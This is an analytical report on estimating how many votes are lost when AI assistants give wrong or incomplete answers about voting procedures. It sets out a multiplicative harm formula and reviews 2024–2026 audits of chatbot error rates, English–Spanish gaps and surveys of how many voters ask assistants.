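# Estimating the real-world harm of procedural voting misinformation from AI assistants

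## What procedural misinformation is and how its harm can be estimated

Procedural misinformation is false, outdated or dangerously incomplete information about how, when, where or whether a person can vote. Typical examples are the wrong registration deadline and the old address of a polling place that has moved. Leaflets, neighbours and local newspapers have always spread some of it. AI assistants are a newer source, and include chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. They generate their own answers to voters' questions. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), state election officials mostly urged voters to be careful with these tools.

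A vote lost to a wrong answer rarely leaves a record. In the official data, someone who stays home because a chatbot gave an expired deadline looks the same as someone who did not want to vote. The number of lost votes therefore has to be estimated from the separate things that must go wrong before an error prevents someone from voting.

### Which errors count

Only false claims about voting procedure count as procedural misinformation, and most research on election misinformation concerns other kinds. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups, tracked false claims around the 2020 US election. Its report, *The Long Fuse*, sorts platforms' rules into four categories: interference with procedure, intimidation of voters, encouragement to commit fraud, and attempts to delegitimize the result. Of the cases the coalition processed, 72 percent were about delegitimizing the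 election. A false story about rigged voting machines may anger a voter, but it isn't procedural misinformation because it doesn't mislead her about practical matters such as when the polls close. Lies about a candidate's record are excluded for the same reason.

Intent does not matter to the definition, although some election bodies use the word "misinformation" more narrowly. *Misinformation and Disinformation*, a guide from Elections Alberta, the Canadian province's election agency, reserves it for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. Under that usage, an outdated deadline from an assistant is misinformation, but the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary is not, because somebody set out to deceive. But a voter who follows the false information loses their vote either way. The two can also overlap, since earlier work by the Institute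 for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online manipulation, showed that hostile actors can influence chatbots' answers on topics with few reliable sources.

An answer can also be wrong without putting a vote at risk. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports 2024 tests in which Meta's Llama 2 produced the claim that Californians can vote by text message, which no state allows. The article also lists as inaccurate a reply from Anthropic's Claude that described fraud allegations in Georgia as "a complex political issue". A voter who follows the Llama answer loses her vote, but the Claude answer contains no voting instructions. Here, "misleading answer" means only an answer whose error or omission could cause a voter who follows it to lose their vote.

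Omissions are hard to classify under that definition. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a US election-protection group's test of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, separates accuracy from adequacy, because an answer may contain no false statement and still leave out the official website where the voter could finish registering. Most people who get such an inadequate answer will still manage to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit of six assistants in ten states, codes an answer as incomplete when its core is right but a voter following it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that wording every incomplete answer is misleading, yet the audit's headline figure for answers that could meaningfully mislead includes only the outdated and inaccurate ones. The same data therefore support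 a strict reading, which excludes incomplete answers, and a broad reading, which includes them. A good deal of the uncertainty about error rates comes from the choice between the two.

### Where a voter can fail

States write most American election rules, counties and towns run the polls, and details change between elections, so an answer that is correct for one state or year can be wrong for another. For example, West Virginia's secretary of state told ABC News that a Harrison County resident who asks about voting without naming the state may get the rules for a Harrison County elsewhere, since seven other states have one.

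Procedural misinformation can concern who is eligible to vote, such as the rules for citizens with a criminal conviction, which differ by state. Nevada restores voting rights automatically on release from prison, but one assistant implied that restoring them required a long process, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*.

In every state except North Dakota, an eligible voter must then register, which means getting onto the official list of voters (Ballotpedia, *Voter registration*). Registration closes before the election in many states. Federal law forbids a deadline more than 30 days before the election, and the average is 19 days, according to the national comparison in the Election Assistance Commission's *District of Columbia* (2026), a profile from the federal agency that supports election offices. Twenty-four states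 and the District of Columbia offer same-day registration, which lets people register and vote on the same day, including Election Day where the state allows it.

Thirty-six states require identification at the polls. A voter who lacks an accepted document, or whose name is missing from the voter list, may get a provisional ballot. According to MIT Election Lab's *Provisional Ballots*, poll workers seal this ballot in an envelope, and officials count it only if they can verify the voter's registration after the polls close. VoteRiders, a group that helps people obtain identification, warns that voters without the right document may have to take further steps afterwards for their ballot to count.

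Going to the wrong polling place can also invalidate some or all of a person's vote. Many voters belong to a precinct, a small district with its own polling place. If a registered voter casts a provisional ballot in the wrong precinct, most states reject it, and the others count only the contests that would have been on the voter's proper ballot. Provisional ballots are therefore an unreliable safeguard. In Massachusetts, which has no same-day registration, officials rejected two-thirds of those cast on Election Day in 2024. Most of the rejected ballots could probably have counted under same-day registration, according to *Provisional Ballots Cast in November 2024 Election*, a summary by Common Cause, an advocacy group that wants the state to adopt it.

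Instead of going to a polling place, a person voting by mail in most states must request a ballot in time, sign it, and return it correctly. Thirty-six states require the ballot back by Election Day. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia have a "cure" process, which lets voters fix defects such as a signature that does not match. Even voters who know the rule can now miss the deadline. *Mail Voting in Turmoil*, published by Bolts, reports that the US Postal Service postmarks mail when it processes it, sometimes days after collection, so a ballot mailed near the deadline may be postmarked too late in states that go by the postmark.

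### Three kinds of error

A discouraging error leads eligible voters to believe that they cannot vote, are too late, or need something the law does not require. Nevada has had same-day registration since 2019, but in the same 2024 tests Proof News reported, four of five chatbots gave a registration deadline weeks before Election Day (PBS, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*). This error does not harm someone who asks in August and registers early as a result, but someone who asks in late October may give up on voting.

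Falsely reassuring errors, by contrast, lead voters to believe they have more time or fewer steps than they do. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, five of the six assistants stated that Arizona voters had five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature. For 2026, the law allows five calendar days. After a Tuesday election, the deadline is therefore Sunday, not the following Tuesday as the assistants' answer implies, and a voter who waits until Monday to fix the signature will not have their ballot counted.

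A misdirecting error sends the voter to the wrong place or office, or on the wrong day. For example, assistants frequently named the wrong polling place when asked about Ohio voters who had missed the deadline for reporting a new address. An error can also be of more than one kind. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as Election Day in 2026, which is the wrong day and also tells voters they have one more day than they do.

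The distinction matters because voters discover these errors at different times. People who arrive at the wrong polling place at noon will probably meet a poll worker who can redirect them before the polls close. Voters who were falsely reassured tend to discover the mistake only after the deadline has passed. Discouraged voters may never discover it because they have stopped looking for information.

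The harm from an error also depends on the state. A voter who is told a registration deadline that is a week too late can lose the chance to vote in a state that closes registration before Election Day, but can still register at the polls in a state with Election Day registration. According to Movement Advancement Project's *Voter Registration Deadlines*, 38 percent of eligible voters lived in states with Election Day registration in January 2026, and 47 percent lived in states that close registration 16 to 30 days before an election.

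Mail ballots show the same split. The advice "post it by Election Day" is sound in some states, but in others a ballot posted that day arrives too late to count. Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, that federal law requires voters to make their choice by Election Day but sets no date for ballots to arrive. Mississippi and 13 other states may therefore continue to count ballots that arrive after Election Day, according to the R Street Institute's *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means* (2026). An auditor who marks answers only as right or wrong will score both cases correctly, but will miss how much the harm from a one-week error varies by state.

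### The harm formula

The expected number of votes lost in an election, L, is a product of six terms:

**L = N × q × e × r × u × d**

- N is the number of eligible voters.
- q, the exposure rate, is the share of eligible voters who put a procedural question to an assistant in that election.
- e, the misleading-answer rate, is the share of answers to those questions that are misleading.
- r, the reliance rate, is the share of people who, having received a misleading answer, act on it without checking.
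- u, the uncorrected share, is the share of those people whom no other source puts right in time.
- d, the vote-loss rate, is the share of those still misled who would have cast a counted ballot and now do not.

Ruth, a hypothetical voter, moved in July to a state that closes registration on October 5 and has no same-day registration. On September 30 she asks an assistant for the deadline and gets October 13, a date from an older law. She counts toward N and, because she asked, toward the share q, while the wrong answer counts toward e. She writes the date on her calendar without checking the state's website, which is reliance. A postcard from the election office or a remark from a colleague could still save her vote through October 5, but a correction on October 6 would be too late, and u depends only on corrections that come in time. On October 10 she tries to register and finds that registration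 has closed.

Whether the answer has caused a lost vote now depends on d. If Ruth would have missed the registration deadline anyway, or would have stayed home in November, the loss is zero. If she had moved to a state with Election Day registration, d would be close to zero for her regardless of what she believed in September.

The product of the last three terms, f = r × u × d, is the number of votes lost per misleading answer. In an invented example, 100 people get Ruth's answer, 50 act on it, 20 of those don't learn of the error in time, and 8 of the 20 would otherwise have voted. Then f is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08, which is about one lost vote for every dozen such answers.

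Each share applies only to the people remaining after the previous step, so multiplying overall averages can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 1 percent of answers misleading and an f of 0.01, and the other half are hard, with 19 percent misleading and an f of 0.09. The averages are 10 percent and 0.05, which multiply to 5 lost votes per 1,000 questions. The true figure is 8.6, because nearly all the misleading answers are to hard questions, where f is higher. Real data could show the same pattern, since assistants seem to do worst on recently changed and conditional rules, where friends and old leaflets are also likely to be out of date.

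A smaller problem is that q counts people while e counts answers, so the formula assumes each voter asks only one question. If 5 percent of answers are misleading, a voter who asks three independent questions has about a 14 percent chance of getting at least one misleading answer.

### What the estimate counts

L is the number of votes that would have counted if the assistant's answer had been correct, but that misled people did not cast or officials did not count. A misled voter who has to make a second trip but votes on that trip adds nothing to L. L is a gross figure, so it does not subtract votes that correct answers helped people cast.

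The unit has a precedent in the "lost vote". *What Is; What Could Be* (Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project, 2001) estimated that 4 to 6 million presidential votes were lost in 2000 through faulty equipment, registration problems and trouble at polling places. *Losing Votes by Mail* (Stewart, 2010) applied the idea to postal voting, describing a "pipeline" that leaks votes along the way, similar in form to the chain above. *Nine Thoughts about Lost Votes by Mail* (Stewart, 2020) later limited the term to voters who did everything the system asked of them. That definition excludes Ruth, who did what the assistant's answer implied instead. Her case better fits a looser definition on Election Updates, a Caltech blog, which describes a lost vote as the gap between a voter's intention to vote and its completion.

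Estimates in that literature can also vary widely. The same blog puts lost mail votes in 2016 at about 4 percent of mail ballots, not 22 percent, and says undelivered ballots are the hardest part to estimate. *Measuring Lost Votes by Mail* (2024) explains why even a count of rejected ballots is misleading. Some rejections are not recorded. Some people whose ballots fail later vote successfully another way, especially if they hear of the problem early, and others never return a ballot because they expect officials to reject it. For assistants, successful second attempts lower u and d. The people who never return a ballot correspond to those discouraged by an assistant's error, and a count of rejected ballots leaves them out.

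L is a total, so two elections with the same L can differ greatly in how fairly the losses are distributed among voters. Good Authority's *Here’s the problem with mail-in ballots* reports that ballots from younger, minority and first-time voters are the most likely to be rejected. All six assistants in the 2026 audit gave complete and accurate answers less often in Spanish than in English.

L also does not measure changed election results. Several thousand lost votes spread across a large state and split evenly between the two parties would change almost no results, but forty lost votes in one town could decide who becomes mayor. Estimating that harm would require knowing where the misled voters live and how they would have voted.

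Lost trust is even harder to measure in votes. *Elections Best Practices Guide Part 1* (2023), written about social media platforms, lists the erosion of trust in election authorities as a harm separate from disenfranchisement. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place may well blame the poll workers who turn her away, and she may keep blaming them even if she then votes at the right polling place.

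## How often assistants get voting procedures wrong

Researchers can measure the misleading-answer rate, e, more directly than any other term in the harm formula, by asking assistants voting questions and checking the answers. But their results since 2024 range from zero to about one half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked, when they asked it and what they counted as wrong.

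The highest figures come from the oldest study, AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It tested five models in January 2024, at a workshop whose participants included Nevada's secretary of state, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News reports that a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate and that expert raters judged more than a third incomplete or harmful. The group also worried that many small mistakes could make voting seem so complicated that people give up, an effect that a count of wrong answers doesn't measure. Companies have since replaced all five models, so these results are of historical interest only.

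### Simple questions

In September and October 2025, States United asked the simplest questions: how to register and when the primary and general elections were in six states. Its researchers found factual errors in about 15 of 216 answers from Google's AI summaries (6.9 percent) and about 23 of 281 answers from ChatGPT (8.2 percent). In January and February 2026, they repeated those questions for three of the six states and added others on polling places, mail ballots, candidates and vote counting. They found no factual errors in the 402 answers.

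That zero should be discounted somewhat, because around February 2, in the middle of the test, Google began replacing its summaries on election topics with bare lists of links. All 79 answers from one of the two Google set-ups were such lists, as were many from the other. A list of links contains no statement about a deadline that could be wrong. At most 323 answers therefore had any text to check, and zero errors in 323 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 percent. The researchers had also dropped North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin by then. But ChatGPT kept answering in full sentences and its error rate also fell to zero, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

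### Conditional and recently changed rules

Assistants do much worse on harder questions. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues tested six models on 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Seven questions were the same for every state and covered topics such as registration, identification and mail voting. The other eight were about the state's own rules, including recent or expected changes. The researchers consulted current and former election officials to keep the questions realistic. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search enabled, which gave 900 answers in each language. The remaining 600 of the study's 2,400 prompts were leading questions about controversies such as voting-machine security. The models refuted about nine in ten of the claims in those prompts, but that result doesn't help estimate e, because the claims were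 not about how to vote.

Before scoring the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a full answer to each one from official sources. An AI model flagged possible faults in every response, and seven analysts then assigned a code. Apart from refusals, there were four:

- accurate, specific and clear;
- ambiguous or incomplete, where the core answer is right but an omission could still cost someone their vote;
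- outdated, where the answer presents an earlier election's dates or a superseded law as current;
- verifiably inaccurate, where the answer contradicts the official position, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact.

In English, 71 percent of answers were complete and accurate. Another 16 percent were incomplete, and 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate, split about evenly between the two. The table shows the share of complete and accurate answers for each model. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are calculated from their English figures and the drops that the researchers report.

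| Model (developer) | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The most accurate model was also the most expensive to run. An average answer cost 17.5 cents from GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents from V4 Pro. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that voters who do not pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. Their data don't quite support this, because they tested the default free version of every model and so compared companies rather than free and paid versions of the same product.

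Four of the 150 questions, under 3 percent of the total, accounted for about a tenth of all the outdated or inaccurate answers in the study. Each of the four received twelve answers (six models, two languages), of which between seven and nine were outdated or inaccurate. The questions concerned Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature, Ohio voters who had not reported a new address, mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, and the papers needed for a Minnesota absentee ballot. On Pennsylvania, every model stated in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, which a court had ruled out in 2025. On Minnesota, models often gave an old rule that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since the law changed in 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness.

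Errors in Arizona and Ohio seem to have different causes. In Arizona, no model scored above 70 percent, and only 23 points separated the best from the worst. The researchers suspect that every model had trouble finding current information about the state's rules. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 percent in North Carolina, so the information was available and the weaker models failed to retrieve or apply it. Newer models should make fewer errors like those in Ohio. Errors like those in Arizona will probably persist until someone publishes the current rules where a search can find them.

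Even when a model can state a rule correctly, it may leave the rule out of a broader answer. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers to direct questions about the digits mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. Voters who do not know about the digits cannot ask about them, so a test made up of direct questions will tend to underestimate e.

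### Spanish answers

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71 to 55 percent, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12 to 18 percent. Omissions accounted for about 64 percent of the lost accuracy. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones but more often lacked the exceptions and details that a voter needs in order to act. The gap was especially wide on one of the most basic questions, whether a person can vote by mail in a given state. In Spanish, 42 percent of those answers were complete and accurate, 35 percentage points below the English figure.

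Literal translation caused further errors, with some answers confusing voting locations with county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building. The gap between English and Spanish answers also had little to do with how difficult a state was overall. Minnesota's English answers were better than average, but it had the widest gap of the ten states, with 77 percent of answers complete and accurate in English and 50 percent in Spanish.

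Excluding omissions, 18 percent of Spanish answers and 12 percent of English answers were faulty. Counting omissions as faults raises those figures to 45 and 29 percent. The Spanish rate is about one and a half times the English rate either way, so that ratio is a reasonable adjustment for Spanish-speaking voters.

Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, also reports a significant gap between the two languages. The consultancy Dewey Digital did the research for the group Innovating for the Public Good. Published on October 26, 2026, it is the latest of these audits and by far the largest. It covers 151,872 answers from seven products, including Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two forms of Google's AI search, on questions about 63 contested races for Congress and governor. It found inaccurate and outdated information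 about voting, and large differences between products. Its questions cover candidates as well as voting, so an error rate for the whole set would not estimate e.

### Referrals to official sites

An incomplete answer does less harm if it sends the voter to an official site that supplies the missing step. In early 2026, States United found that only 39.4 percent of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's election website. Before the switch to links, 55.6 percent of Google's AI summaries mentioned it.

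ChatGPT mentioned the state site in 88.2 percent of its answers about the closest polling place, compared with 33.6 percent of its answers to all other questions. States United attributes this to the assistant not having the voter's address, which means it must point to the state's lookup tool. Referrals were therefore most common when the assistant had no answer to give. A voter who gets a definite, wrong registration deadline has more need of a referral, because nothing in the answer suggests checking it.

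After Google's switch, the recorded referral rate fell to zero because a list of links contains no sentence recommending anything. This probably overstates the loss to voters. In private browsing, the lists still included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, where voters could read the rule at its source. But voters had to find those links among about ten, with no indication of which were official.

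De la Fuente and colleagues report higher referral rates, 81 percent in English and 69 percent in Spanish, but only for their leading questions about fraud and election security. For ordinary voter questions, they counted citations instead, and 60 percent of those were to government sources. The mix of sources was a poor predictor of accuracy. Government sites made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and 38 percent of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models.

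OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products shortly before the midterms. By October 20, 2026, ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local election officials, and its responses included links to official sources, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for Claude. States United and de la Fuente and colleagues ran their tests before these changes. For the last weeks before the election, de la Fuente and colleagues' error rates may be too high for ChatGPT and Claude, and States United's referral rate for ChatGPT is probably too low. Gardner's report appeared six days after OpenAI's announcement, too soon to show much of the effect.

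### Why the rates differ

The choice of states and questions may explain most of the difference between States United's zero and the 12 percent that de la Fuente and colleagues found. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or faced lawsuits. They warn that their results reflect these "higher-risk contexts" and are not a national estimate. Across both languages, 28 percent of answers for Ohio were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 7 percent for Georgia, so a national figure could vary widely depending on which states are selected.

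Much of the remaining difference between studies comes from how they treat omissions. States United's figure of zero counts only false statements. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 6 percent of answers inaccurate. Including outdated answers doubles that figure, and including incomplete ones as well raises it to 29 percent.

Web search also matters, because without it a model can only draw on training data that may predate the current rules. De la Fuente and colleagues enabled search, but models don't always use it when it is available. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources, which suggests that no search took place, were complete. Among such answers in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. These answers may also have come from harder questions, so the lack of a search may not be the only cause. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet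 4.6 searched the web for 92 and 95 percent, respectively, of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. That leaves 5 to 8 percent answered from memory, and the test measured only whether a search happened, not whether the answers were right.

Another difference is how the researchers reached the models. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of the six through an API, the channel that software uses to send a model questions, rather than through the apps that voters use. The apps can add protections that the API leaves out. On Claude.ai, for example, Anthropic supplies standing instructions with every conversation, and a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner that directs the user to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that voters may see different responses from those recorded in the study.

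The objection is stronger for referrals than for errors. A banner gives voters somewhere to check, which lowers the reliance rate and the uncorrected share, but a wrong deadline shown with it still counts toward e. The standing instructions could improve the answer itself, though nobody has published a comparison of the same voting questions asked through the API and the consumer product. Testing the consumer product also doesn't guarantee a better score. The researchers tested Muse Spark by hand in Meta's own chatbot, and it had the lowest score in the study, but that comparison is only suggestive because they tested the other five models through the API.

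De la Fuente and colleagues also asked each question only once per language, although the same model can answer differently on another attempt. This matters little for an average over 900 answers but more for a single model's score in a single state. That score is based on 30 answers, so each one moves it by more than three points. North Carolina's low of 27 percent, for instance, represents eight good answers out of 30.

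Real users also differ from test accounts because they add personal details and ask follow-up questions, and some products remember earlier chats. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III that studies this variation. The researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy. A voter who mentions having moved last month might get a better answer than the test did, because the model has more information, or a worse one, because the rule for recent movers is more complicated.

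Finally, no audit tested assistants on the days when the most people ask about voting. Elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai in the week described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October. On Election Day, the share was more than 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Answers may improve by then because news sites and election offices have published the current dates. But late court rulings and last-minute polling place changes are also most likely to make an assistant's answers wrong in those final days.

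Some widely reported figures cover more than voting procedure. In May 2026, Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer can fail that test by citing a partisan website, which does not cause anyone to lose a vote, so neither figure should be used as an estimate of e. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If this is also true of voting questions, voters cannot tell from an answer's appearance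 whether they need to check it.

### Which kinds of error the audits record

None of these audits reports how many errors were discouraging, falsely reassuring or misdirecting. De la Fuente and colleagues separate outdated answers from inaccurate ones, which identifies the source of an error but not what it would lead a voter to do. A date from a past election, for example, can be too early or too late. V4 Pro gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses, but the published totals do not show which of these errors would have made a voter late.

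The individual examples can be sorted, however. The Minnesota witness rule is a discouraging error, because a voter who is away from home and knows no Minnesota voter or notary may give up on an absentee ballot. The Pennsylvania error is also discouraging in form, since it describes a requirement that no longer decides whether a ballot counts. Although it is included in the 12 percent, it should result in almost no lost votes, because a voter who believes it will date the envelope.

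Falsely reassuring errors include the one about Arizona's signature deadline and a recurring claim that anyone may return another person's ballot, which some states restrict with criminal penalties. Muse Spark gave August 4 as the date of Arizona's 2026 primary, which the state had moved to July 21. Anyone who followed that answer would have arrived two weeks after the polls closed, so the error was also misdirecting. The Ohio polling-place errors and the Spanish answers that confused election offices with voting locations were misdirecting too.

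About half of the roughly 30 wrong answers to the four worst questions discouraged voting, counting Pennsylvania and Minnesota together. These questions stand out because so many models failed them, and the share among other errors could be quite different. Until an audit classifies errors by their effect, any estimate of harm has to assume what share of them discourage voting.

Omissions are harder still to sort. De la Fuente and colleagues list answers that left out a deadline, gave only some of the accepted identification documents, or did not mention that a voter without identification can cast a provisional ballot. Leaving out the deadline is falsely reassuring, while the other two omissions are discouraging because they make voting look more restrictive than it is. These omissions share a code with milder gaps, so the 16 percent of answers coded incomplete includes some that could easily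 cause a voter to lose their vote and others that would only make them search again.

### A range for the misleading-answer rate

A reasonable central estimate of e for English-language questions in 2026 is 5 percent, with a range of 1 to 15 percent. The estimate rests partly on judgement because no audit used a representative sample of the questions voters ask. Two rough calculations give about the same figure.

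One way to estimate the rate of serious errors is to start with the products people use. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot in the United States, and GPT-5.5 gave faulty answers of any kind in 10.7 percent of English cases. Across all six models, 12 of every 29 faulty answers were serious errors, meaning they were outdated or inaccurate. If the same proportion holds for GPT-5.5, its rate of serious errors is 10.7 × 12/29, or about 4 percent. The same calculation gives about 7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

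The other starts from the questions. Suppose that a third of voters' questions are as hard as those of de la Fuente and colleagues, with 12 percent of answers misleading, and that the rest are as simple as States United's, with a rate of half a percent. Then:

**e = (1/3 × 12%) + (2/3 × 0.5%) ≈ 4.3%**

The share of hard questions is a guess. If it were two-thirds, e would be about 8 percent, and if it were one-tenth, e would be under 2 percent.

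The low end of the range, 1 percent, would apply if voters mostly asked simple questions or if the data from Democracy Works removed most of the remaining errors. The high end includes the full 12 percent and about a fifth of the incomplete answers, assuming that most omissions would not lead to a lost vote. An estimate of 29 percent would require assuming that every omission is dangerous and that every state is as difficult as the ten in the study, which the researchers advise against. For Spanish, multiplying by 1.5 gives a central estimate of 7 or 8 percent and a high end of about 22 percent.

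A local error rate, where one exists, is also a better basis for an estimate than a single national rate. For example, seven of twelve answers to a question about Ohio residents who moved shortly before an election were wrong, so any estimate of votes lost in that group should start from those answers.

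## How many voters ask assistants, and how many act on the answer

A misleading answer can lead to a lost vote only if an eligible voter receives it and acts on it. The exposure rate, q, describes how many people ask, and the reliance rate, r, describes how many of the people misled act without checking. Surveys from 2026 measure the use of chatbots for voting questions fairly directly but provide much less information about AI search summaries. Most of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments on shopping, medicine and fact-checking, which apply to voting only by analogy.

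### From chatbot use to voting questions

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. In it, 49 percent of adults said they use chatbots, and 42 percent said they use them to search for information. Pew's question-by-question results show that the 42 percent is a share of all adults, equivalent to 86 percent of chatbot users. A photo caption in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) mistakenly gives it as a share of chatbot users, which would make it only about 21 percent of adults.

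Even the correct figure is a poor guide to q. It includes everyone who has ever used a chatbot, even if only to look up a recipe, and most voters have no procedural question in a given year. They are already registered, haven't moved since the last election, and know where to vote.

In a later Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted between October 12 and 18, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for election information (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the New York news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that 76 percent of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71 percent were checking something they had heard, and 65 percent wanted information about candidates' lives and careers. Only 40 percent asked about registration, polling places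 or voting by mail.

Forty percent of 8 percent is about 3 percent of adults, or one-thirteenth of the share who search with chatbots in general.

| What US adults report doing in Pew's 2026 surveys | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Using a chatbot at all (February) | 49% |
| Searching for information with a chatbot (February) | 42% |
| Getting news from a chatbot (February) | 13% |
| Using a chatbot for information on the 2026 elections (October) | 8% |
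| Asking a chatbot about registration, polling places or mail voting (October) | about 3% |

The 3 percent is the best direct evidence on q, but it is imprecise. Only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, so the 40 percent has a margin of error of 5.7 points. With that and the smaller margin on the 8 percent, the survey is consistent with anything from 2 to 4 percent of adults.

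Pew's survey also probably missed people who first asked an assistant about voting after interviews ended, 16 days before the election. By then many registration deadlines had passed, but most people had not yet voted. Anthropic found that the share of US Claude conversations about elections and voting was roughly ten times higher on Election Day than in the mid-October week it had reported earlier, which suggests that much of the interest came after the survey. Some of those conversations will have been about results or candidates, and some will have come from people Pew had already counted.

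The question's wording also misses a few people who asked about voting. Pew's category covers registration, polling places and mail voting, so a person who asked only about identification or about voting after a criminal conviction may not have ticked it. Faulty memory can also inflate the count, and some respondents will have counted a question about candidates as a question about voting.

### Why other polls give higher numbers

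Polls with broader questions find much more use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, about 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44 percent who do so at least occasionally, more than five times Pew's 8 percent. The two results are compatible because Verasight's group can include someone who once asked a chatbot to explain a tariff, which doesn't count toward q.

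*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The question measured intentions six months before the vote and asked about candidates rather than voting procedures. The pollsters also recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, which may attract heavier users of technology. The poll is mainly useful for estimating q because it compares chatbots with other sources; 62 percent of the same voters expected to use Google Search.

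British evidence has a similar limitation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed about 2,500 people around the 2024 general election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues report in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) that as many as 32 percent of chatbot users, and 13 percent of eligible voters, had used conversational AI for political information relevant to their choice. Pew's comparable American figures from two years later are 15 percent of chatbot users and 8 percent of adults. The gap may partly reflect timing, because the British survey asked about the week before the election and Pew's October interviews missed the late rise in use.

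The British figure of 13 percent describes people deciding how to vote, so it is not a value for q either. If the same share of election users had asked about procedure in Britain as in America, q would have been about 5 percent. The true figure was probably lower, because British voters have less procedure to ask about. One registration deadline applies across the country for a general election, and local councils send registered voters a card that names their polling station.

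### What company logs can add

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people ask their assistants where and how to vote. Counts of these questions would not rely on people's memory, as survey answers do, but the published figures cannot replace a survey.

Anthropic reports that about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in September 2026 were requests for advice on whom to vote for. That figure excludes procedural questions, such as when registration closes, so it is not evidence that they are rare. The company's broader mid-October figure of 0.51 percent combines procedure with candidates, polling and election news.

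Both figures also count conversations, while q counts people. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a week's conversations are about elections and that no user has more than one of them. If users average two conversations that week, about 1 percent of them asked about elections. If they average twenty, 10 percent did. Pew's results show how large the gap can be in practice, since 40 percent of those who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, far more than one would guess from Anthropic's 0.01 percent.

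Claude's users are also a small and unusual group. Six percent of adults told Pew in February that they use it, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT. To measure q from its logs, a company would need to report how many distinct US accounts asked a procedural question at any point in the election season.

### People who never chose to ask an assistant

A voter who types "registration deadline Ohio" into a search engine may get an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot. States United gave this as a reason for testing Google's summaries alongside ChatGPT. These voters count toward q, but a survey about chatbots will miss them.

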